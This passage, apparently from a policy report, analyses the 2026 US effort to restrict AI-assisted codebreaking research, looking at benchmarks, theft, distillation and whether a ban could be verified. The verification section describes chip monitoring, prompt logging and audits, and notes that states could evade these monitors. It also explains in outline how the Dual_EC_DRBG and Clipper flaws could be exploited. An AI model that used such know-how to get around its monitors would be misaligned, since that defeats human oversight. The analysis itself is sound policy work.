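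The procedure matters as well as the wording. Companies would need to know the test before release, get a decision by a deadline and be able to appeal. The judges in Bernstein's case in the 1990s found roughly these safeguards missing. The June order had no published test, and 90 minutes is too short for a company to show that its model falls below a threshold.

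## Restrictions on research inside AI companies

Export rules apply once something is about to leave a company or a country, and the NSA's voluntary review of the 1980s began with a finished manuscript. In late 2026 US officials tried to intervene earlier, asking AI companies to stop a line of research before it produced anything to export or publish. They also considered deciding who could do the research and seeing its findings first.

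The research was cryptanalysis, the study of how to break encryption and signature schemes, using AI models that the companies had not released.

### From private talks to a public warning

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that talks between AI companies and the government began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause. VandeHei names no sources and could not tell whether every company had complied.

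In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, two unnamed people said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request and that Google's cryptography research had effectively stopped in November. One of them said Anthropic paused in October. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*, adds that Chen wanted such work shared only with people who needed to know about it. OpenAI declined to comment.

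"Pause" may be too strong a word, because some research may have continued. The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The pause also didn't stop all publication, since Anthropic released its four lattice papers on 30 November.

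The government made its first public statement on 2 December, when the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged the operators of classified and military networks to move to post-quantum cryptography faster.

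In the guidance that came with this warning, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that it does not approve for those networks, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). It did not claim that anyone had weakened these methods, so the list does not show what the companies found. Eight large technology companies backed the warning. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

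On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed part of the story in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in part of the cryptography that internet users depend on. The flaws are in the mathematics, not in anyone's code. The companies added that the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They named no schemes and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also did not mention the pauses, and without the dates outsiders cannot tell whether the pauses came before or after the discoveries.

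| Point | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Three US agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI |
| There is no immediate threat to the public | The same agencies and companies |
| Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding methods and adding safeguards | Both companies |
| The findings do not compromise RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites and online banking | Two unnamed people who spoke to the *Financial Times* |
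| The NSA asked for the pauses | Unnamed people who spoke to the *New York Times* and Reuters |
| Chen restricted research at OpenAI | An internal message that The Information reviewed |
| The NSA is considering permanent rules | Two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters |
| Whether the rules would be binding, who would enforce them and whom they would cover | Nobody yet; Reuters could not establish any of this |

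### The rules under consideration

Reuters' sources described three proposals, which the NSA has shared with the companies. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings in AI-backed codebreaking. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised safeguards of this last kind for both their internal and commercial models.

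A clearance is permission to see classified information. The government normally grants it only to US citizens who have passed a background check. Companies that do secret work for the government are familiar with this requirement, but officials have rarely used it to restrict theoretical science, according to the Geo News report.

The legal basis for these restrictions is unclear. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows officials to classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. A theorem that a company's model finds on the company's computers does not obviously qualify. The government could ask Congress for a new law, but the NSA sought similar powers around 1980 and failed to get them. It could also write the restrictions into contracts with AI companies, or use an export-control notice like the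 one it sent Anthropic in June. Such a notice could keep foreign staff away from the work, but it would not by itself require Americans to hold clearances.

Officials may not need a formal rule if companies feel unable to refuse a request. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that expects the same officials to examine its next model has good reason to cooperate. This arrangement is quick to set up, but it leaves companies no decision to appeal, and outsiders cannot judge whether officials treat every company alike.

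A clearance rule also assumes that the dangerous knowledge is in people's heads. The researcher who supervised the attack on HAWK was not an expert on lattices, and Claude Mythos Preview did most of the mathematics. Clearing a company's cryptographers would achieve little if hundreds of their colleagues could ask the same model for a similar attack. The company would have to restrict access to the model, or train it to refuse such requests from anyone without clearance.

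### Theft by other states

According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. VandeHei also points out that the companies are responsible for their own security. The fear is reasonable because the main idea of an attack on encryption may be short enough to fit in an email, unlike model weights, which are very large files. A spy who understood the idea might not need to copy anything.

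If a company stops the research, it will have no new attacks to steal, but its model could still be stolen. A thief with the weights could ignore the pause and use the model to develop the attacks. The threat of theft is therefore at least as good a reason to strengthen security around the best models as to halt the research.

Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would be free to do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The joint statement partly supports his view, because two companies found weaknesses separately, though they did not reveal whether they had found the same ones. Soghoian is independent of the AI companies, but he has worked on privacy for the American Civil Liberties Union and Senator Ron Wyden, both longstanding critics of NSA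 surveillance.

Officials could answer that they need only a delay. The usefulness of a delay depends on how far foreign models lag and how long it takes to replace the weak schemes. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that China's models are about 90 days behind. The government's deadlines for replacing old encryption are years away. If both figures are roughly right, a pause that began in October 2026 would provide protection for very little of the time before those deadlines.

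### Weaknesses that take years to repair

Software companies can often fix an ordinary bug within days. But when the mathematics of a cryptographic scheme has a weakness, everyone who uses the scheme has to replace it, including manufacturers whose equipment has it built into the chips. Chen warned OpenAI's staff that a breakthrough could be more disruptive than the emergency patches websites are used to, and could "melt the internet".

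The official timetable for the replacement is slow. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June, federal agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, with everything finished by 2035. Even a pilot project has until 31 December 2027, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). The earlier deadline for key agreement makes sense because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them after someone finds an attack. The NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. Later upgrades can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied, so even a short delay in finding the attack has some value.

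Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that people who find a threat to working systems should be careful about disclosing it, particularly while engineers need time to respond, but objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that a company can keep a finding secret and continue looking for others, while a halt would leave cryptographers relying on schemes nobody has tested with the strongest tools. Goldwasser is an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, as *Fortune* disclosed alongside the article.

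The slowness of repairs supports Goldwasser's position at least as much as it supports the NSA's. An early warning is more useful if replacing a scheme takes four years than if it takes four days. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but after finding the weaknesses they brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, also set a target of 2027 after the government's warning. Neither decision would have come so soon if Anthropic and OpenAI had not done the research.

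Searching for a flaw is harder to justify when nobody could fix it in time. Suppose a model found an easy way to forge the signatures on software updates for equipment that owners cannot upgrade. The company would have to keep the method secret for as long as the equipment stayed in use, and an early warning would help the owners only if they could afford to replace it. A selective rule could stop research into breaking signature schemes like these while allowing tests of schemes that engineers can still change.

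### Whose decision it is

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" in a podcast broadcast on 6 December. He said the government is right to decide how companies do such work and "who sees what when", because it has a strong interest in encryption. The NSA has not confirmed asking for a pause, so Altman's remarks are the clearest on-the-record sign that the government has claimed this decision.

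Altman has a point about accountability. A mistake could harm people who never agreed to the risk, and nobody elected the managers of an AI company to take it. But OpenAI also benefits from this position. It needs officials' goodwill to release its models, and a rule for the whole industry would prevent a rival from getting ahead while OpenAI waits. If the government makes the decision, OpenAI bears less of the blame when something goes wrong.

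OpenAI's position is not entirely consistent. In a joint statement published the day before the podcast, OpenAI and Anthropic cited Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two positions are compatible if Altman wants the government to control access and publication but not to stop the work. Each discovery improves the reputation of the models both companies sell, so they too have an interest in continuing the research.

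Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose supporters include large technology companies, thinks the government should not restrict the research at all. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026), he argues that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed, and that the United States should rely on open research and responsible disclosure. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, found the same view among large companies and independent experts.

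Castro and Altman are partly answering different questions. Even if elected officials should make the final decision, they still have to choose a policy, and it could be Castro's. They could also give the job to an agency other than the NSA. Private companies cannot settle either matter among themselves, but Congress could settle both in public, with testimony from people who have no stake in the outcome.

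### Lost months and barred colleagues

By early December, Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, according to one of Reuters' sources. Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find its attack on HAWK, so 24 consecutive searches of that length would fit into 60 days. Some would probably have found nothing, but that would also have been useful, as it was when Anthropic searched unsuccessfully for better attacks on lattice schemes without extra structure. Engineers can't use such results if a company never runs the search or is not allowed to describe it.

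The loss also matters for competition with China. A pause in cryptanalysis shortens the time US companies have to run a given search before Chinese companies can run it too. If they have 90 days and pause for 60, they have 30 left to find a weakness. The pause does not change the gap between US and Chinese models, because it does not slow the development of new models.

Foreign cryptographers may have more to lose. The other source told Reuters that the government could classify some of these researchers' own work in a way that barred them from reading it. For example, a Dutch researcher at a US company might find an attack by questioning a model. If the company gave the NSA the first look and the agency classified the result, the researcher, who normally cannot get a clearance, would lose access to it. US companies, which employ foreign experts around the world, would have to ask for exemptions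 or give the most important research to Americans.

A clearance rule would also shut out many of the people who could repair the damage. Two Belgians designed AES. Eike Kiltz, whose group in Bochum posted one of the October attacks on elliptic curves, helped design the scheme that became ML-KEM, and most of its other designers worked in Europe. If an American model found a flaw in ML-KEM, the rule could keep the finding from the team that knows the scheme best. Exempting a scheme's designers would help, but officials would have to approve each exemption while the flaw remained unfixed.

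### Telling cryptanalysis from other mathematics

Chen's instruction covered problems that "might break cryptography". A researcher can easily apply this to a request to factor an RSA key, but applying it to ordinary mathematics is much harder because people often discover only later that a theorem helps an attacker.

In a 1982 paper on factoring polynomials, Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published a method for finding short vectors in lattices. Within a few years cryptanalysts were using it to break encryption schemes, and it is still a basic tool for attacking lattice cryptography. The 2022 attack on SIKE relied on a geometric theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, long before anyone proposed SIKE. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the logic problem 3-SAT, led to a new elliptic-curve algorithm within days.

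Officials could define restricted research by its purpose, by a list of problems and schemes, or by its results. The table shows how each definition would apply to different kinds of work.

| Work | Defined by purpose | Defined by a list | Defined by results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for an attack on HAWK | Restricted | Restricted if the list includes HAWK or its lattice problem | Restricted only once the attack works |
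| Designing a faster 3-SAT algorithm | Free | Free, unless the list includes 3-SAT | Free while the algorithm is too slow to help |
| Proving Kani's theorem | Free | Free | Free for 25 years, then a step in an attack |
| Testing ML-KEM and finding no weakness | Restricted | Restricted | Free |
| Proving that a program implements ML-KEM correctly | Free | Restricted, unless the rule exempts verification | Free |

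A definition by purpose would interfere least with other mathematics, but it depends on the researcher's intent, which can be hard to establish when AI agents choose their own subproblems. Anthropic's internal model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm with no human input. An agent that started with a question about number theory could arrive at an attack nobody asked for. A definition by results would cover that attack only after it existed, so it could support a first-look rule but not a pause. Officials would probably need to combine the two by requiring approval for deliberate attacks on schemes in use and requiring researchers to report anything dangerous that turns up elsewhere.

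Such a rule would not affect most provers. Lean's checker and Mathlib are not research projects inside a company, and an engineer could still use a company's prover to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem or verify an operating system. Encryption code is harder to classify. Reuters' sources described limits on finding weaknesses in cryptographic "algorithms", which should not cover proofs that a program follows a published standard. But a company that fears breaking the rule may block every request that mentions ML-KEM, which would hinder verification as much as any other crude topic filter.

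Defining restricted research by a list would also cause problems for pure mathematics inside AI companies. A list that included "problems on lattices" or "elliptic curves" would cover large parts of modern number theory, including much of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A list of named cryptographic schemes and key sizes would be narrower, but an attack on an unlisted general problem could still break a listed scheme.

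### First sight for an agency that breaks and protects codes

A newly found weakness in a cryptographic scheme puts the NSA's protective work in conflict with its codebreaking. NSA's *News & Highlights* covers the protective work, including measures the agency announced in October to help the government's most sensitive networks move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency's defenders want everyone on their side to stop using the weak scheme, while its codebreakers would like foreign targets to keep using it. A public warning helps the defenders but makes the weakness less useful to the codebreakers.

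Suppose a company finds a practical attack on a scheme that banks use worldwide. At present, it can tell the scheme's designers and the NSA on the same day. Under a first-look rule, the NSA would know before the designers. If the NSA could also classify the finding, it could decide whether the designers were ever told. Reuters did not report that the NSA has asked for the power to suppress findings, but the fear that it could classify foreign researchers' work suggests that people in the talks consider suppression possible.

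Both sides can find some evidence in the agency's record. Castro recalls Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that became a NIST standard with the NSA's involvement. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it multiplied both points by a secret number s, derived its next secret number from sP, and released most of sQ as output.

Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. The output leaves out only 16 bits of the number that identifies sQ, so they can try all 65,536 possibilities. Multiplying the right candidate by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next secret number. From there they can predict everything the generator produces, including encryption keys. The NSA had supplied P and Q, and outsiders could not check whether it had kept d. NIST withdrew the generator after documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed that the NSA had secretly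 worked to weaken cryptographic standards.

The agency's conduct in 2026 looks better. VandeHei considers the government's approach smart and proactive, and reports that the NSA issued its December warning sooner than even the companies had expected. The NSA did not name a broken scheme, but it gave network operators a remedy they could apply without knowing which one is weak. VandeHei also believes the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the strongest models and deal with an encryption crisis.

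The conflict would be worst if a weakness affected foreign targets and ordinary Americans but not the NSA's own networks. This could easily happen, because many websites still use the methods that the NSA told operators to remove in December, and the agency does not approve those methods for its own networks. It would then risk little by keeping quiet about a weakness in them and could gain a good deal of intelligence.

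Sending each finding to CISA and NIST at the same time would ensure that agencies with a mainly civilian role also knew about it. Both agencies would need their own experts, since NIST's reliance on the NSA was part of the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG. A fixed deadline for telling the scheme's designers would limit how long the government could keep a weakness secret.

Outsiders also need to remain free to test what the government recommends. The Clipper chip, which the NSA helped design in the 1990s, attached a record to each conversation so that investigators could recover the key. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found that the check on this record was only 16 bits long. A user could try fake records until one passed, then hold a conversation that investigators could not decode. Under the rules now being considered, a company researcher using AI to look for such a flaw might first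 need a clearance, and would have to show the flaw to the NSA before anyone else.

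## How fast the capability spreads and whether a ban could be checked

A clearance rule or an export licence is useful only while the people it shuts out cannot get the same ability some other way. They might download an open model that has caught up with the closed ones, train a copy on a closed model's answers, steal the weights or the method, or make the same discovery themselves.

A government that wants other countries to accept the same restriction also needs to know whether they comply. Inspectors could probably learn to detect a huge training run, but they have almost no way to tell when someone asks an ordinary AI model to look for a weakness in a cipher.

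### Open and closed provers on one test

Most developers report a score on PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems written in Lean. Many of the scores below come from a comparison in *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026). A problem counts as solved if the prover succeeded at least once, even if it had many tries.

| Prover | Developer and country | Parameters | Score | Date | Licence or access |
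|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | DeepSeek, China | 671 billion | 7.1% (1,024 tries) | April 2025 | Open weights |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Princeton and partners, US | 32 billion | 13.0% (184 tries) | August 2025 | Open weights |
| Hilbert | Apple and UC San Diego, US | Undisclosed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 70.0% (1,840 tries) | September 2025 | Open code, closed model |
| Aleph | Logical Intelligence, US | Undisclosed | 75.8% | November 2025 | Closed |
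| Seed-Prover 1.5 | ByteDance, China | Undisclosed | 87.9% | December 2025 | Closed |
| AxProverBase | Axiomatic AI, Spain | Undisclosed (Claude Opus 4.5) | 54.7% | February 2026 | Open code, closed model |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover | Meituan, China | 560 billion | 41.5% (118 tries) | March 2026 | Open weights, closed search program |
| Goedel-Architect | Princeton, US, using a DeepSeek model | 284 billion | 75.6%, or 88.8% with prose sketches | June 2026 | Open weights and code |
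| Aleph | Logical Intelligence, US | Undisclosed | 100% | August 2026 | Closed |
| NEAR AI's prover | NEAR AI, using DeepSeek V4 | Not given | 100% | August–September 2026 | Open-weight model |

Aleph had solved 500 of the 660 problems then in the set by 30 November 2025, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* (2025). Goedel-Architect, an open system, reached almost the same percentage about six months later, in June 2026. The gap then seemed to close. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) dates Aleph's perfect score to 25 August, and *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists several systems that solved every problem in August and September, including one built on DeepSeek V4.

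Part of this is an illusion, because a test cannot separate provers that solve every problem. Some of the problems also date from the 1960s, and their solutions are in books and on websites that developers use for training. Chung and colleagues therefore tested Goedel-Architect on the 2026 US olympiad, which took place after their models' training data ended. It solved three of the six problems, each time starting from a prose proof by Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. Axiom's prover, also a closed system, leads a leaderboard of harder formalization problems on Lean's website, with 264 solved.

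Most of the open system's score comes from its search program. Chung and colleagues tested the same DeepSeek model in three setups on 200 of the problems. It solved 6.5% when it wrote whole proofs without help, with 32 tries per problem. It solved 54.5% when it had Lean's error messages and a search tool for Mathlib, and 76% inside Goedel-Architect.

Goedel-Architect first writes a plan that breaks the theorem into lemmas, then tries to prove all the lemmas at once. When one fails, it revises the plan and keeps the lemmas it has already proved. In 292 of the 672 problems, it proved that at least one lemma was false. In one problem about binary numbers, a lemma was based on the assumption that doubling a number adds a zero to the end of its list of digits. Lean's library lists the last digit first, so the zero belongs at the front, and the prover found that the lemma fails for 5. The program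 then corrected this lemma and the ones that depended on it.

A paper that describes such a method gives other developers most of what they need to rebuild it. The underlying models are also easy to get. LayerLens' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AIME 2026* notes that V4 Pro has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it.

### What a simple agent on a rented model achieves

Someone who has no suitable open model can rent a closed one. Requena and colleagues did this with AxProverBase, their simple loop around Claude Opus 4.5. It proved 54.7% of PutnamBench and also did well on problems closer to research. On FATE, a set of algebra problems, it proved 98% of the easiest level, 66% of the middle level and 24% of the hardest. DeepSeek's specialised prover, with 64 tries at each problem, proved 62.7%, 3% and none. On LeanCat, which covers category theory, AxProverBase proved 59% in one run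 and DeepSeek's prover 9% in 32 tries.

AxProverBase used about 4.2 million tokens per PutnamBench problem, while Hilbert used 1.88 billion for a nearly equal score in a single run. In the same loop, Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models, which often tried to import parts of Mathlib that had moved or never existed. A company that cut off a customer's access to its models would therefore take away much of the agent's ability, even though the agent's code is public.

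The cost of running these systems fell quickly. Chung and colleagues estimate that one full run of the benchmark cost about $163,000 for Hilbert, $8,467 for AxProverBase and $294 for Goedel-Architect. The Goedel-Architect paper appeared about four months after the AxProverBase paper, and its system was 29 times cheaper and solved more problems.

Open code can also follow a closed result within weeks. Axiom's closed prover solved 8 of the 12 problems during the December 2025 Putnam competition and the rest in the following days. On 20 January 2026, *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu, 2026) announced an open-source agent that had solved all 12 using Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2. This release made the search program public but not the models, which stayed with their owners.

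### A gaming computer or a room full of chips

To run a model, a computer has to hold the model's weights in memory. The weights take up roughly the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one, so a model with 4 billion parameters at two bytes each needs about 8 gigabytes. The estimates below leave out working memory, so the actual requirements are higher.

| Model | Memory for the weights | What could hold it |
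|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover, 4 billion parameters | 8 GB at 16 bits | A gaming computer |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | 64 GB at 16 bits | One data-centre chip with 80 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 284 billion | 284 GB at 8 bits | One server with four to eight such chips |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 3 trillion | 1.5 TB at 4 bits | About 20 such chips, in several servers |

*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is made by the Chinese company Moonshot.

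Small provers have improved a lot. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that its model with 4 billion parameters solved 86.1% of miniF2F, a set of school competition problems. DeepSeek's model from the year before, which is 168 times larger, solved 82.4%. Small provers do much worse on harder problems. The best prover of around 32 billion parameters in *Compile to Compress* (2026) solved 110 PutnamBench problems, or about 17%.

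Researchers can even build a modest prover without any large model. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained one at Charles University in Prague with less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power used for Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. It proved 50.8% of the problems in the miniF2F benchmark, with 16 tries at each, and they released the weights, the training data and all the tools. A law against downloading foreign provers would not stop a university group from repeating this work.

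Strong results take far more hardware. Seed-Prover 1.5 was allowed up to ten days on an Nvidia H20 chip for each problem. Using all of that time on all 672 problems would take one chip more than 18 years. Claude Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK cost about $100,000, which is well beyond a hobbyist's budget, but many companies and nearly all governments could afford it. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, $100,000 would rent about 830 chips for the 60 hours the attack took.

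### Three months behind, or seven

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score on a general index. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, because this measure grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

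Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in 2026 on its own general index. In cybersecurity, Barry's report for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months for slightly older open models, and six to ten for most of 2025. The gap also depends on the kind of test. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train for.

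None of these figures directly measures how long others would need to find a new piece of mathematics:

- They compare models that the public can use. An unreleased model found the 3-SAT algorithm, and others produced the lattice papers and the Navier–Stokes result. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.
- They rely on tasks whose answers somebody already knows. Finding a flaw in a browser is a different skill from finding a hidden symmetry in a lattice.
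- They say little about large searches. A model that is slightly worse on a test might still find an attack if its owner paid for ten times as many attempts.

The real lag behind the best closed models could be longer than published estimates, since those models are private. It could also be shorter, because once a result is announced, everyone knows the problem has a solution. After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers had simpler proofs within days.

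A direct test would give an open model $100,000 of computing and ask it to break HAWK. The attack is now public, so the test would be fair only for a model whose training data ended before July 2026. ProofBench, which Epoch AI tracks, is closer to this test than most benchmarks are, because its 100 graduate-level problems are private and Lean checks every answer. However, it gives models the theorems to prove, so it doesn't test whether they can come up with the theorems themselves.

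These differences affect the argument over the codebreaking pause. The 90-day lag that one of Reuters' sources used, which is close to Raschka's figure for general ability, would leave the American companies 30 days ahead after a 60-day pause. If the lag in cybersecurity is a better guide, they had a lead of at least 180 days and would still be at least 120 days ahead after the pause.

### Copies made from a model's answers

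In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Distillation is common and often legitimate, and one version of the open prover Kimina is a distilled model with 8 billion parameters. Distillation becomes a way around a restriction when the strong model's owner hasn't agreed to it.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with all three, so it is not a neutral source, and it is hard to know how much of their progress came from those exchanges. According to 송's *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro also faced a distillation controversy in October.

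Formal proofs suit this kind of copying unusually well because Lean's kernel can automatically reject every faulty proof, whereas a developer who collects essays or medical advice has to work out which answers are good. AxProverBase cost $12.60 per attempt and succeeded slightly more than half the time on PutnamBench, so each correct proof cost about $23, and 10,000 checked proofs would cost about $230,000. Millions of lines of AI-written Lean are also free to download, including Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

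Finished proofs leave out the failed attempts, which may be what a model most needs to learn how to search for proofs. A company can limit copying by hiding its model's reasoning and closing suspicious accounts, but it can't easily do so without inconveniencing engineers who send thousands of verification requests for legitimate reasons.

A closed model's answers can help an open system even without training on them. Goedel-Architect, an open system, failed to solve nine problems in 4 to 12 runs each. Chung and colleagues then gave it a prose proof of each one from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, and it used the ideas in them to write formal proofs of all nine.

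### Theft and rediscovery

Evidence of theft is harder to collect, since victims rarely disclose it and a competent thief may never be noticed. Weights have leaked before. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone had put them on a file-sharing network. People also steal methods. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

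A model's size offers a little protection against copying. The 1.5 terabytes of a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about three hours and twenty minutes to copy over a one-gigabit connection, and a company can notice and block a transfer that large. The weights of a 4-billion-parameter prover would take about a minute over the same connection.

A secret method can spread without being leaked or stolen, because other people can discover it independently. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, invented what was essentially RSA in 1973. The agency kept it secret, but Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found it independently four years later. IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a general method of attacking ciphers, by 1974 and agreed to keep it secret. Academic researchers published it around 1990. Secrecy lasted four years in the first case and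 about sixteen in the second, at a time when only a few dozen people worked in the field.

The lead a company gets from a secret result may now last for a much shorter time. OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and announced it a day apart, and they also separately found the weaknesses they disclosed in December. Companies that train similar models on the same literature and use them on the same famous problems should expect to find many of the same things. This evidence is biased, though, because it leaves out secret results that others haven't found.

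### What inspectors could see

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how one country might check another's AI work. It covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. At the low end, 2,000 chips for 60 days provide 2.88 million chip-hours. The attack on HAWK used an estimated 50,000 chip-hours, less than 2% of that.

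The table compares three cases: a small prover on one computer, a training run on thousands of chips, and a general model in an existing data centre secretly used for banned mathematics.

| Method | Small prover | Large training run | General model asked to do mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing-power records | Nothing | Chip purchases, electricity and rental bills | Normal use |
| Chip monitoring | Nothing on an ordinary computer | How much work the chips did, and probably what kind | The request itself, but only with monitors that log prompts |
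| Site inspection | An office | Buildings, cooling equipment and chips | A data centre doing its usual work |
| Model audit | Its abilities, if the owner hands it over | The abilities of the finished model | That the model could do the work, but not whether anyone asked |
| Whistleblowers | Two or three possible witnesses | Hundreds | A handful |

**Computing-power records** work well for national totals. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Such records would help an inspector notice that a country had far more chips than its declared data centres contained, but would not help detect a small prover. Adapting a 4-billion-parameter model using 10 billion tokens of Lean proofs takes, by the usual estimate, 6 × 4×10⁹ × 10×10⁹, or 2.4×10²⁰ operations. A single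 chip that sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in a week.

**Chip monitoring** could be more precise. Baker and colleagues describe on-chip security features that log what each chip runs, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure electricity use. An inspector could then rerun a random sample of the declared work on a trusted machine and check whether the results match. Sampling finds large violations much more easily than small ones. A hundred random checks are almost certain to hit a forbidden project that makes up a fifth of a data centre's work, but have only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of hitting one that makes up a thousandth.

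Baker and colleagues think that power sensors would probably miss small uses of a large model, because the power used could fall within the sensors' margin of error. Features inside the chips and devices on the network might catch these uses, and could record every prompt. But a monitor that reads prompts about codebreaking could reveal to a rival the weakness that the rule is meant to contain. A machine that both sides trusted would therefore have to analyze the prompts and report only whether the work broke the rules. Much of this equipment does not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around it until much more research is done. Provers could help with that research by verifying the small programs inside the monitors, so tight restrictions on provers would make the monitoring harder to trust.

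**Site inspection** is familiar from nuclear agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives a critical role to challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a place they suspect. Other countries can treat a refusal as a violation. Inspection makes more sense for a building full of chips that draws as much power as a town than for a mathematical search, which is harder to detect than uranium enrichment. Enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can pick up with a cloth, while a search leaves only files, which the owner can encrypt or delete. Inspectors would also need a reason to choose one office over a million others.

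**Model audits** test what a system can do. They could establish that a new model exceeds an agreed level of ability, if the developer shows the inspectors its best one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that secret models in internal use are harder to monitor than released ones. A more basic problem is that any leading model is likely to be good at the mathematics of codebreaking, so a high score doesn't show what its owner has used it for. An auditor can usefully check whether a public service refuses requests to attack a cipher, but the company's own staff may have a version that doesn't refuse.

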